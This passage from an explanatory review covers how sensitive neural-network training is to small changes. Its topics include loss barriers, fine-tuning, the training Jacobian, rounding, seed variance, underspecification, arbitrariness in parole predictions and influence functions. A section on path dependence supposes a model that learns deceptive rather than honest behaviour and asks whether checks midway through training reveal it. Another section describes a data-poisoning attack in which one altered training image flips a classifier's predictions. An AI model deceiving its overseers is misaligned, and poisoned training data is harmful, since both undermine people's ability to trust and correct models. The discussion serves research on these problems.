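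Because a barrier can separate two versions of the same function, Kwok and colleagues also tried to match the hidden units of the two networks. Reordering the second network's units did not lower the barrier, as it should have if both networks had learned the same units in a different order. A better matching method might still lower it, but the networks' internal signals also differed, and differed more when the barrier was higher. The perturbations therefore probably changed what the networks computed.

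They also varied the training procedure:

- A warm-up ten times as long made training more stable.
- A wider network with fewer layers and a similar number of weights was more stable still.
- Adam, a method that adapts the learning rate for each weight, made training less stable than ordinary gradient descent.
- The results for batch size are unclear. The main text reports that batches four times as large improved stability, but the appendix reports higher barriers for them.
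- The paper contradicts itself in the same way about weight decay, a technique that keeps shrinking the weights slightly during training.

Combining the wide network with the long warm-up reduced sensitivity more than either change alone, but perturbations at the start of training still caused barriers. The wide network had about as many weights as the deep one, so the result for width does not show that larger models are more stable in general.

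### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. It starts from weights that already encode useful patterns, so one might expect it to be more stable, and for image classifiers it usually was. Kwok and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. They perturbed one copy almost immediately after fine-tuning began:

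| Size of the perturbation | Distance between the final weights | Loss barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 39.4 | 0.00 |
| 0.1% | 39.5 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 40.4 | 0.00 |

A perturbation 1,000 times as large led to almost the same final distance. Fine-tuning therefore amplified the small perturbations far more than the large ones, which no linear model can reproduce. Yet the two networks always ended in the same loss valley, so a large distance between their weights did not imply a loss barrier between them.

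Pre-training is the general round of training that comes before fine-tuning. Networks that had completed only 0.24% of it were about as unstable as networks trained from scratch. Networks pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 were more stable than those trained in the reverse order.

More pre-training sometimes made the final weights of fine-tuned language models more sensitive to perturbation, even when it improved accuracy. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT language models from published checkpoints, or saved copies of the weights, taken at steps 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 of pre-training. The last checkpoint led to the largest barriers on two tasks that involve classifying how a pair of sentences is related. One of these tasks, QNLI, involves classifying whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. After fine-tuning, the last checkpoint also had the highest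 accuracy on QNLI, at 91%, compared with 89% and 84% for the earlier ones.

Kwok and colleagues saw a similar loss of stability when they fine-tuned OLMo, a language model with about a billion weights, on mathematical word problems. They compared checkpoints after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens (pieces of text). The effect also appeared in image models. Of two models of the same size, the one with an extra round of training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high.

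They suggest that long pre-training may fit a model so closely to its original data that it becomes brittle. Their evidence is that the last MultiBERT checkpoint scored worse on the affected tasks before any fine-tuning. This evidence is weak because on QNLI, which has two possible answers, the last checkpoint scored 44% and the first 54%, both close to guessing. Each fine-tuning result is also an average of only two runs. The experiments show that pre-training can reduce stability, but not how often or why.

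### Whether early training is chaotic

Several of these papers call early training chaotic. By the definition in the previous section, this would mean that tiny differences grow exponentially on average for as long as training continues. Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distances nor the barriers grew exponentially over the course of training. With exponential growth, a perturbation 100 times smaller should also give a distance 100 times smaller at every step until the distances reach their ceiling, but the curves for perturbations of different sizes nearly coincided.

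This rules out steady exponential growth throughout training, but not a short burst at the beginning. The small networks in the previous section separated exponentially for only a few dozen steps. Such a burst would be almost invisible on a curve that covers 25,000 steps. It would also explain why the size of the perturbation hardly mattered, since small and large differences would all reach the same limit early.

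"Highly sensitive early in training" describes these networks better than "chaotic", which is misleading. The networks lose most of their sensitivity to small perturbations within the first few percent of training, whereas a chaotic system stays sensitive. The perturbations also lack a stable growth rate, so engineers cannot use the formula for the prediction horizon to calculate how many steps ahead a forecast will hold.

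Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, looked for when this sensitivity ends. They added a perturbation of size $10^{-7}$ to one of two identical image classifiers and compared the networks at many later times. For VGG-16, a large barrier appeared only if the perturbation came before about step 2,500 and the comparison came after that step. The disagreement rate behaved similarly. For ResNet-20, the cutoff was somewhere between steps 100 and 500.

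Zhou and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel to study training after this point. The kernel is a table that gives, for each pair of training examples, how strongly a small training step on one changes the network's output for the other. It changed rapidly in the first phase. In the second it kept changing, but only within a narrow range of directions, which they describe as a cone. These later changes still mattered for performance. When the researchers replaced the rest of training with a linear approximation, the final network generally did worse the earlier they made the switch. They inferred chaos in the first phase from the network's sensitivity to small changes, without measuring how fast the differences grew, and their evidence covers only image classification.

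Summers and Dinneen found no such early phase. They trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs, then let the noise differ. The spread in final accuracy was nearly as large as when the noise differed from the start, and it fell only gradually as they lengthened the identical phase. By Frankle and colleagues' standard, such networks are stable long before 10% of training.

The two results are compatible because two networks can end in the same valley and still make different predictions, as the two linear models with no barrier between them did. Kwok and colleagues also found differences in the internal signals of networks with no barrier. The type of disturbance matters too, because noise that differs at every step for 450 epochs can move a network much further than one tiny change. Jordan's single changes to one weight caused less disagreement the later they were made. After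 the early phase, therefore, disturbances mostly don't change which valley a network ends in, but they can still change many of its individual predictions.

### The training Jacobian

The experiments so far try one perturbation at a time. Belrose and Scherlis instead calculated the effect of every tiny change in the starting weights at once. If $F(\theta_0)$ is the final set of weights and $\delta$ is a tiny perturbation, then

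$$F(\theta_0+\delta)\approx F(\theta_0)+J\delta$$

Each entry of the training Jacobian $J$ gives the change in one final weight per unit of change in one starting weight. For a least-squares model trained for $t$ steps, $J = (I-\eta H)^t$, so differences in the starting weights fade, persist or grow along the eigenvectors of $J$. For a neural network, computing $J$ requires differentiating through every step of training.

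The small digit classifier that Belrose and Scherlis used has 4,810 weights. Its Jacobian stretches or shrinks perturbations by a different factor, known as a singular value, in each of 4,810 perpendicular directions:

| Number of directions | Effect of training on a tiny perturbation |
|---|---|
| about 500 | magnifies it, in some directions by orders of magnitude |
| about 3,000 | leaves it almost unchanged |
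| about 750 | shrinks it |

The groups have no sharp boundaries, and these rough counts leave about 560 directions unassigned.

The table helps explain why almost any perturbation can set off the growth, even one that isn't aimed at a sensitive weight. Of the 4,810 directions, 500 are magnified, so a random perturbation has on average about 10% of its squared length in them. Its component in those directions is therefore about a third as long as the whole perturbation.

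The perturbation size at which the approximation breaks down also varies greatly by direction. Along one of the unchanged directions, the approximation was accurate for perturbations spanning seven orders of magnitude. Along the most strongly magnified direction, it failed once the perturbation's length reached somewhere between 0.1 and 1. The effect of a large perturbation is therefore easy to predict in most directions of this network, but hard to predict in those where training changes the perturbation most.

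The unchanged directions depend mainly on the images in the training data. They were similar for different random seeds, and even when Belrose and Scherlis shuffled the labels, but they almost vanished when random noise replaced the images. When training could move the weights only along the unchanged directions, the network needed about 4,000 of them to learn. Preventing the weights from moving along the unchanged directions did almost no harm.

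Changes along these directions affect a network's outputs on random noise but hardly affect them on ordinary images. On images with inverted colours, too, their effects were not much smaller than those of other changes. A developer who tests two such networks only on ordinary images could therefore miss differences that remain from their starting weights.

The method requires too much computation for large models. For a network with 61,706 weights, the Jacobian has more than 3.8 billion entries, and computing its singular values alone took hundreds of days of processor time. Most of the singular values were again very close to one. The Jacobian can forecast the effect of a tiny change to a completed run, but it can't replace training, because calculating it requires following the whole run.

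### Rounding and exact reproducibility

Training runs with identical settings can differ because computers round the results of their calculations. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones.

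Graphics chips split long sums among many processors that work in parallel. The partial results can arrive in a different order on each run, which can change the rounding. In one test by Summers and Dinneen, this changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%. Training then amplified such differences until pairs of runs disagreed on 10.5% of the test images, the same share as for runs with different starting weights.

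Engineers cannot control this variation with a seed, only by forcing the chip to add numbers in a fixed order, which usually takes longer. The fixed order slowed operations by about 15% in the software library that Summers and Dinneen tested. The language model training runs in *Pre-training under infinite compute* were reproducible to the last bit on Google's TPU chips. This reproducibility also helped the researchers resume interrupted runs.

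Being able to repeat a run exactly helps with finding bugs and checking someone else's results. It also makes the copy-and-perturb experiment possible. But a fixed order of addition normally holds only for one combination of chip and software, so a different chip may bring the rounding differences back.

Training that is exactly reproducible is still just as sensitive to small changes. Suppose an engineer changes one setting, keeps the seed, and sees accuracy rise by 0.3 points. The rise could easily be luck, even though everything else was the same. When Summers and Dinneen changed a single weight by the smallest possible amount, accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of about 0.30 points. Averaging 25 runs of each version would reduce this figure to about 0.06.

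To make a model's answers more repeatable, developers have to reduce the effect of its sensitivity to small changes in training, for example by averaging the predictions of several networks. Summers and Dinneen found that pairs of single networks disagreed on 10.7% of images, while pairs of averages disagreed on 6.9% when each average combined two networks and on 2.0% when each combined twenty. Training twenty networks takes twenty times as much computation as training one. Averaging five copies saved during a single run reduced disagreement to 6.1% without extra training, though all five copies must process every new image.

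## What differs between repeated training runs

Repeated training runs usually reach similar accuracy but give different answers on many individual test examples. When one run scores higher than another, its model may really be better, or the test set may happen to contain more of the images it gets right. Jordan's 60,000 runs on CIFAR-10 are enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Luck on the test set

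Some seeds gave accuracies above 95%, over half a point above the average. To find out whether these seeds had produced better networks, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. A better network should do well on both. But after the full 64 epochs of training, accuracy on one half barely predicted accuracy on the other. The runs in the top quarter on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 percentage points, and the best network on the first half was no better than average on the second.

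Errors on different images were also nearly independent of each other. For example, 36.2% of the networks labeled one image correctly and 60.7% labeled another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would label both correctly, and 21.83% did. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five deviated from independence by more than two percentage points.

For a test set of $n$ inputs, the expected variance of the error rate between runs has two parts:

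$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)V_{\text{model}}+\tfrac{1}{n}V_{\text{input}}$$

$V_{\text{model}}$ is the variance between runs of the underlying error rate, which is the rate on an unlimited supply of inputs like those in the test set. $V_{\text{input}}$ measures how much the result on a single input varies between runs. It is the average of $p(1-p)$ over inputs, where $p$ is the share of runs that get an input wrong. A larger test set shrinks the part of the variance that comes from $V_{\text{input}}$ but not the part that comes from $V_{\text{model}}$.

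Jordan estimated $V_{\text{model}}$ by subtracting the variance that independent errors would produce from the variance observed. In standard deviations, measured in percentage points, the results were:

| Length of training | Observed test accuracy | Independent errors alone | Underlying accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.145 | 0.033 |

After short training, some networks are better than others even beyond the test set. After full training they are almost equally good, so an engineer who tries many seeds and keeps the top scorer is mostly selecting for luck on the test set. Across 1,000 ImageNet runs, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.118 percentage points on the test set and 0.034 points on the distribution the test set was drawn from.

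Raising the learning rate can make real differences in accuracy between runs appear again. In Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiments, a learning rate of 0.5 gave the highest average accuracy. Doubling it raised the standard deviation of test-set accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 percentage points, but increased the estimated variance of underlying accuracy fivefold.

### Calibration and disagreement

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Repeated training runs can be calibrated in a similar sense, if the share of runs that give an answer is treated as the confidence in that answer. If the runs are calibrated, then among the images that 30% to 40% of networks label "cat", 30% to 40% are cats.

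Calibration explains how often runs disagree. Suppose a share $q$ of runs answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question. If the runs are calibrated, "yes" is correct for a share $q$ of such questions. A randomly chosen run is therefore wrong with probability

$$q(1-q)+(1-q)q=2q(1-q)$$

Two randomly chosen runs also disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$, so the average disagreement rate equals the average error rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) proved this for any number of classes in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*. The equality roughly holds for Summers and Dinneen's image classifier, which had an error rate of about 10% and a disagreement rate of 10.7%.

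The variance of the result on a single yes-or-no question is $q(1-q)$, which is half the error rate on average. If underlying accuracy hardly varies, the variance of test accuracy on $n$ inputs is therefore about the error rate divided by $2n$. With 10% errors and 10,000 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.22 points. Jordan made 511 yes-or-no tasks from the CIFAR-10 classes, and the formula predicted their standard deviations almost perfectly. Engineers can forecast this part of the variation from a single run's error rate.

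Jiang and colleagues also proposed using disagreement between runs to estimate a model's error rate without labels. In their image experiments with a shared training set, the error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular. It works only if the runs are calibrated on the new data, and checking this requires labels. They also found that calibration gets worse where the runs disagree more, which is where a warning would be most useful.

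### Equal on the standard test, different elsewhere

Jordan's finding about underlying accuracy applies to inputs like those in the training data. When the same 1,000 ImageNet networks classified sketches instead of photographs, the standard deviation of their underlying accuracy rose from 0.034 to 0.257 percentage points.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues studied such differences in detail in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. The house-price model is a simple case, because its starting weights determine the prices it predicts for unfamiliar houses.

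D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier pre-trained on 300 million images. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9 (0.11) | 86.2 (0.09) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
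| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The spread in accuracy on pixelated images is too large to be explained by the finite size of the test set. Independent errors on 50,000 images would give a standard deviation of at most 0.22 percentage points. Some copies therefore handled pixelation better than others, and accuracy on the standard images did not reliably predict which ones.

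Models also fail on unfamiliar data because relying on a misleading clue can improve their accuracy on the training data. A skin-cancer classifier, for example, may learn to look for the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots. Every run should then develop much the same fault. With underspecification, the training data do not determine whether the fault appears, so it may appear in one run but not the next.

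The same study included ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Their performance varied significantly more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. A similar experiment with skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy for one skin type varied more than chance would easily explain, but D'Amour and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory.

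In a later summary, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021), D'Amour and Heller add that the seed affected how heavily language models relied on links between gender and occupation. They recommend that developers list every property they need and test for each one directly. These tests catch only the differences that somebody thought to look for.

### Different strategies from the same data

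Repeated training runs can produce language models that solve the same task in different ways. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in data order and the starting weights of the final layer. On ordinary test sentences, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

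McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on pairs of sentences that share the same words but differ in meaning. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The worst models apparently classified one sentence as implying the other because they shared words, and even the best had not fully learned to use word order.

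Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for traces of models' generalization strategies in their weights. Models with similar strategies had little or no loss barrier between them, while models with different strategies often had a large one. The models fell into two main clusters. Those in one cluster relied on shared words regardless of sentence structure, while those in the other were sensitive to structure but tended to use a different shortcut. The researchers also found clusters in models that classify whether two questions mean the same thing.

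The barriers measured on ordinary test sentences helped predict behaviour on the specially designed ones. But the two groups' results for sentence implication are not independent evidence, because Juneja and colleagues used the models that McCoy and colleagues had trained. The clusters also differed somewhat in accuracy on the ordinary sentences.

### Averages and single answers after fine-tuning

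Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, measured both kinds of variation on the same tasks. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds per task and compared all ten pairs of models. The figures are percentages, except for the standard deviation, which is in percentage points:

| Task | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Disagreement rate |
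|---|---|---|---|
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 94.53 | 0.16 | 3.2 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text (BoolQ) | 85.05 | 0.24 | 5.2 |
| Does a word have the same meaning in two sentences? (WiC) | 68.4 | 2.83 | 20.9 |
| Which cause or effect is more plausible? (COPA) | 73.2 | 12.83 | 32.4 |

On BoolQ, the five models have similar accuracy, but two of them give different answers to about one question in 19. On COPA, even average accuracy is hard to predict, probably because some runs barely learned the task. Five seeds are too few to estimate how often this happens.

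These results also show how calibration can fail. The BoolQ models are wrong on about 15% of questions but disagree on only 5.2%, so they must share many of their mistakes. McCoy and colleagues' models do too, with an error rate of about 16% and a disagreement rate of 6.9%. Starting from the same pre-trained model probably contributes to this. In both cases, using disagreement to estimate the error rate would have given a figure that was far too low.

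Larger language models can also vary between seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs of a model with 35 billion weights. The runs' scores had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, but with only three runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. Even if 4.4 is correct, the paper estimates that detecting its largest effect, a difference of 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per version.

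People can sometimes predict the direction of a change but not its size. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning made models' answers substantially more harmful in every case tested, but one small model's harmfulness score after four epochs ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed.

### A person judged by one of several models

Suppose a prison could use any of 100 equally accurate models to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend, and 50 of them predict that he will. The prison uses only one model, so a random seed may decide whether he gets parole. Accuracy can justify using one of these models, but not choosing one that predicts he will reoffend over one that predicts he won't. If the models are calibrated, about half of the people in his position will reoffend, so the data do not determine whether he will. The output of a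 single model does not show whether the other 99 agree with it.

*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) introduced self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same training procedure make the same prediction about a person. If a share $q$ of the models predict "yes", self-consistency is $q^2+(1-q)^2$. It is 1 when all models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that about 20% of predictions in COMPAS, a widely studied dataset on reoffending, had a self-consistency of about 0.5. The models were random forests, which combine many decision trees. They differed in both their training samples and their random choices.

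Arbitrariness is not always this common. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, compared 78 similarly accurate linear models on data from prisons in Catalonia. On average, two randomly chosen models gave the same prediction for 91% of people, and all 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70%. If each model were wrong about 35% of people, the average agreement between two models could in theory be as low as 54%. The models gave different weights to the same facts, but they tended to make the same mistakes and disagreed mainly about people close to the threshold. They also had to meet extra conditions, such as lowering the risk score for progress in rehabilitation, which may have made them more alike.

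Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. Compared with their ordinary linear models, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labeled as likely to reoffend from 43.0% to 27.8%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. The rule stops a prisoner's score from depending on which model happens to be used, but choosing it means deciding which kind of error is worse. In medicine, Lockfisch and colleagues found that combining several models and withholding an answer when they conflict reduced arbitrary diagnoses and improved accuracy, though someone else then has to decide the withheld cases.

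Human judgment may also prevent arbitrary scores from leading to arbitrary decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 19,545 applicants to a selective American university. Two similarly accurate models, trained on slightly different data, placed 73.2% of the applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each applicant, admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

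Seeing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The effect was probably small in absolute terms, but the margin of error includes increases of up to about one point. Because only about 4% of the applicants with conflicting scores got in, an increase of that size would have raised their chances by roughly a quarter.

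### What repeated runs have in common

Much of what a network learns is the same in every run. McCoy and colleagues evaluated 100 models on 9,815 ordinary test examples. All 100 got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong, so the seed made no difference to correctness on 72% of the examples.

Networks also tend to learn examples in a similar order. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, found this in many image datasets and one text dataset. The order was most similar between networks of the same design. Networks of different designs also learned the same examples first, and the more powerful ones then learned others. The pattern disappeared on some artificial datasets, so it depends on the data as well as the networks.

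*The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2024) compared whole training runs. It described a network at each moment by the probabilities the network assigned to every possible answer for every image, so a run traces a path through a space with very many dimensions. Networks with different designs, sizes, starting weights and training methods all stayed close to the same low-dimensional surface. Larger networks followed similar paths to smaller ones but moved along them faster.

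Despite this regularity, runs can disagree about individual inputs. A surface can capture most of the change during training but miss the small differences that decide borderline cases. Two runs can also learn the easy examples in the same order but differ on the hard ones.

### Path dependence

Path dependence is the degree to which the final model depends on the route training took. It matters to AI safety researchers because they would like to check a model midway through training, when it may be easier to understand and less capable of causing harm, and they need to know whether what they find will still hold at the end.

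Suppose a network can develop either honest or deceptive behaviour, and what it learns first makes one of them easier to learn. If training is highly path dependent, that early advantage lasts. Researchers can then predict the final behaviour by testing the network midway through training, and can change it with a small early intervention. But two laboratories with slightly different procedures may get models that behave differently, so they would have to copy each other's methods very closely to get the same behaviour.

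When path dependence is low, training produces much the same model whatever the network learns first. A late reorganization might replace both the honest and the deceptive behaviour with something else, which would make the check midway through training useless. But developers could learn more about the next model from a finished one, even if the two were trained slightly differently.

Early checks are reliable only if the differences between runs last. If a run stayed chaotic throughout, it would be extremely sensitive to its starting weights, but its state halfway through would be of little use for predicting its final state. Juneja and colleagues found some evidence that differences do last. During fine-tuning on question pairs, models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly part of it, while some near the boundary moved to the other cluster, so a midway check would have been more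 reliable for the central models.

Similarity between repeated runs with different random seeds does not show how much a deliberate intervention could change the model. Even if only one random start in a quadrillion led to a certain kind of model, a simple change early in training might produce it every time. In one demonstration with a small network, penalizing large weights for only the first 100 steps or so changed how the network divided up its inputs, and the effect lasted for at least 5,000 further steps. People disagree about whether similar runs mean that path dependence is low, partly because some use "path dependence" only for differences that arise in ordinary runs, while others include the effects of deliberate interventions.

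There may be no general answer to how path-dependent training is, because path dependence can vary between training procedures and between properties of the same model. Average loss may hardly depend on the path training takes, even if particular behaviours do. Low path dependence is also hard to prove, since two models that agree on every available test may still differ on other inputs. If path dependence does vary between procedures, developers could treat it as a design choice.

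Most of the experiments so far use a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own actions, so its early behaviour also affects what data it receives later. A model that happens to favour one strategy gets more practice with it and less with the alternatives, so a small early difference can grow.

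## Small changes to the training data

A developer may want to know how deleting one record or correcting one label will change a model. For least squares, the leave-one-out formula gives the exact answer. Most other models require an approximation, and the usual approximations have often failed in neural networks. Stein and Raidl compare the training data to the environment of a complex system. They list sensitivity to the data as one of three properties that make learning opaque, along with feedback and sensitivity to the starting weights.

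### Influence functions

In the 1970s, statisticians developed the influence function, the standard approximation of the effect of small changes to the training data. Koh and Liang (2017) applied it to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

Suppose the weights $\hat\theta$ minimize the average loss over $n$ examples. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimizes the average loss plus $\epsilon L(z)$. The minimum moves by some small amount $\Delta$. The slope of the average loss at the new point is about $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss, and the total slope there must be zero, so $H\Delta + \epsilon\nabla L(z) = 0$. Deleting the example corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, which gives

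$$\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The loss on a test input then changes by approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

As with least squares, badly fitted examples and those whose slopes lie along nearly flat directions have the most influence.

The earlier model with one weight and three examples (inputs 1, 2 and 2; labels 1, 2 and 5) has a best weight of about 1.67. The average curvature is $9/3 = 3$, and the slope of the third example's loss is $2 \times (3.33 - 5) = -3.33$. The influence function estimate of the weight change from deleting that example is $-3.33/(3 \times 3)$, or about −0.37. The true change is −0.67. The estimate is too small in size because it omits division by 1 minus the example's leverage (4/9). With thousands of ordinary examples, the error would be negligible.

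The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex and that training has reached its minimum. Logistic regression with a ridge penalty meets both conditions. When Koh and Liang deleted handwritten digits from such a model's training set, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

### One altered training image

Koh and Liang also used influence functions to attack a classifier. They trained Inception v3, a large image network, to tell dogs from fish using 900 images of each. They then shifted the pixels of a single training image in the direction that the influence function predicted would do the most harm, retrained the model, and repeated both steps up to 100 times. The total change was so small that storing the image in the usual 8-bit format would have rounded it away, but it flipped the model's predictions on 16 of 30 test photographs of one author's dog.

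They also targeted test images one at a time. The original model classified 591 of 600 correctly. Altering one training image flipped the prediction for 335 of these (57%), altering two flipped it for 77%, and altering ten flipped it for all but one.

Koh and Liang's result is weaker evidence that training amplifies tiny changes than it appears, because they retrained only the top layer of the network. With the earlier layers frozen, training was equivalent to logistic regression on a fixed list of features. The loss of logistic regression is convex, so there were no separate local minima for the altered run to converge to.

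Most of the amplification happened before any training, as the altered image passed through the frozen layers. The alteration moved the pixels by less than 1% of the typical distance between a training image and the centre of its class, but it moved the features by about as much as that distance. The top layer was therefore trained, in effect, on a very different example. The attack also pushed the example along a direction in which the other training data varied little, as in the ill-conditioned problem in the section on linear models.

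The effect was also larger than an accidental change would have caused, because the researchers searched for the most harmful alteration and applied it to an image that contained both a dog and a fish. The model was only 77% confident about that image, compared with at least 90% for every other training image. So the experiment shows that predictions can depend heavily on invisible details of one image, but it isn't evidence of chaotic training, especially since the researchers calculated the direction of the effect in advance.

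### Why the estimates fail in deep networks

Influence functions often predict the results of retraining poorly when all of a model's layers are trained. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traces this failure to several causes.

The most basic problem in predicting the effect of deleting a training example is that the result depends on where the new run starts. Suppose a linear model has two weights and is trained on two examples, with inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0) and labels 2 and 1.5. Gradient descent fits both with the weights (1.5, 0.5). If the second example is then deleted and training continues from these weights, they don't change, because they already fit the remaining example. If training instead restarts from (0, 0), it ends at (1, 1), and the prediction for (1, 0) falls from 1.5 to 1. The influence function gives a change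 of zero, which is right for continued training but wrong for retraining from scratch. Neural networks usually have many solutions, so they have this problem too.

Influence function estimates can also differ from the results of actual training because the original training was unfinished. Engineers often stop before the loss reaches its minimum. If they then delete an example and train further, much of the change comes from the extra training and would have happened without the deletion. The Hessian of an unfinished network may also have zero or negative curvatures, so people add a positive constant to every curvature to make the formula usable. This keeps the estimate close to the existing weights, while actual training can move away from them.

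Bae and colleagues deleted 20 examples, one at a time, from the training data of several networks that recognize handwritten digits. The table gives the rank correlation between the influence estimates and what happened to the test loss, where 1 means that the estimates put the deletions in exactly the right order:

| Network | Retraining from the original start | Continuing from the finished weights | Continuing while holding the other predictions in place |
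|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions, the correlations in the first column are indistinguishable from zero. The last column instead concerns what would change if the model unlearned one example but otherwise kept behaving as it does now. Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions estimate this change fairly well, and that the estimates are good enough for finding mislabeled data, but they don't help someone who is about to retrain.

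This also explains the encouraging correlation of 0.86 that Koh and Liang reported in 2017 for a small network in which every layer was trained. They retrained the network from its finished weights and tested only the 100 examples with the largest estimated influence.

Noise between runs also makes the effect of deleting one example hard to measure. The smallest possible change to one starting weight altered about a tenth of the answers of Summers and Dinneen's classifier, so most of the changes after a single deletion may be unrelated to the example's content. Suppose the deletion raises the expected loss on some input by 0.001, while that loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. It would take about 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

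### Differentiating through the whole run

One response is to fix every random choice and ask only about the run that actually happened. The training map then depends on the data alone, and a computer can differentiate it. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, did this for networks of practical size. Let $c_i$ be the importance of example $i$ in training, normally 1, and let $f$ be the finished model's loss on some test input. By the chain rule,

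$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial c_i} = \sum_t \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_{t+1}}\cdot\frac{\partial \theta_{t+1}}{\partial c_i}$$

The last factor is the direct effect of the example on step $t$, which is zero unless the example was in that step's batch. The other factor measures how much a slight shift of the weights after that step would have changed the final loss. It is computed backwards from the end of training, and for plain gradient descent each backward step multiplies it by $I - \eta H_t$. The same matrix governs differences between runs in a linear model, except that here the curvature $H_t$ changes from step to step.

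Working backwards requires the weights from every training step, and storing them all would take far too much space. The method saves the weights from a few steps and recreates the rest by rerunning parts of training, which is possible only because the run is exactly reproducible.

To test the predictions, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the data, retrained with the same random choices, and compared the rankings of the predicted and actual losses. With 1% of the data removed, the correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier methods. It was 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, where earlier methods did no better than chance. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%, because the method extrapolates linearly from the original dataset.

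These figures are remarkable given how sensitive earlier experiments found training to be, and they depend on the training map being smooth, so that doubling a small change to the data roughly doubles its effect. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that ordinary training procedures often violate this condition, and that their derivatives frequently come out as infinite.

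They measured smoothness by training three times, on the original data and on versions shifted by one and two small steps in the same random direction. If most weights move the same way in both steps, the map is smooth in that direction. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, several design choices made it smoother, including:

- wider layers;
- normalizing the signals before the nonlinear function instead of after it;
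- scaling down the network's final output.

The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the best ones, so this kind of predictability is partly a design choice. But the high correlations hold for procedures that researchers had selected or adjusted to be smooth, so they don't show that an arbitrary training run is predictable.

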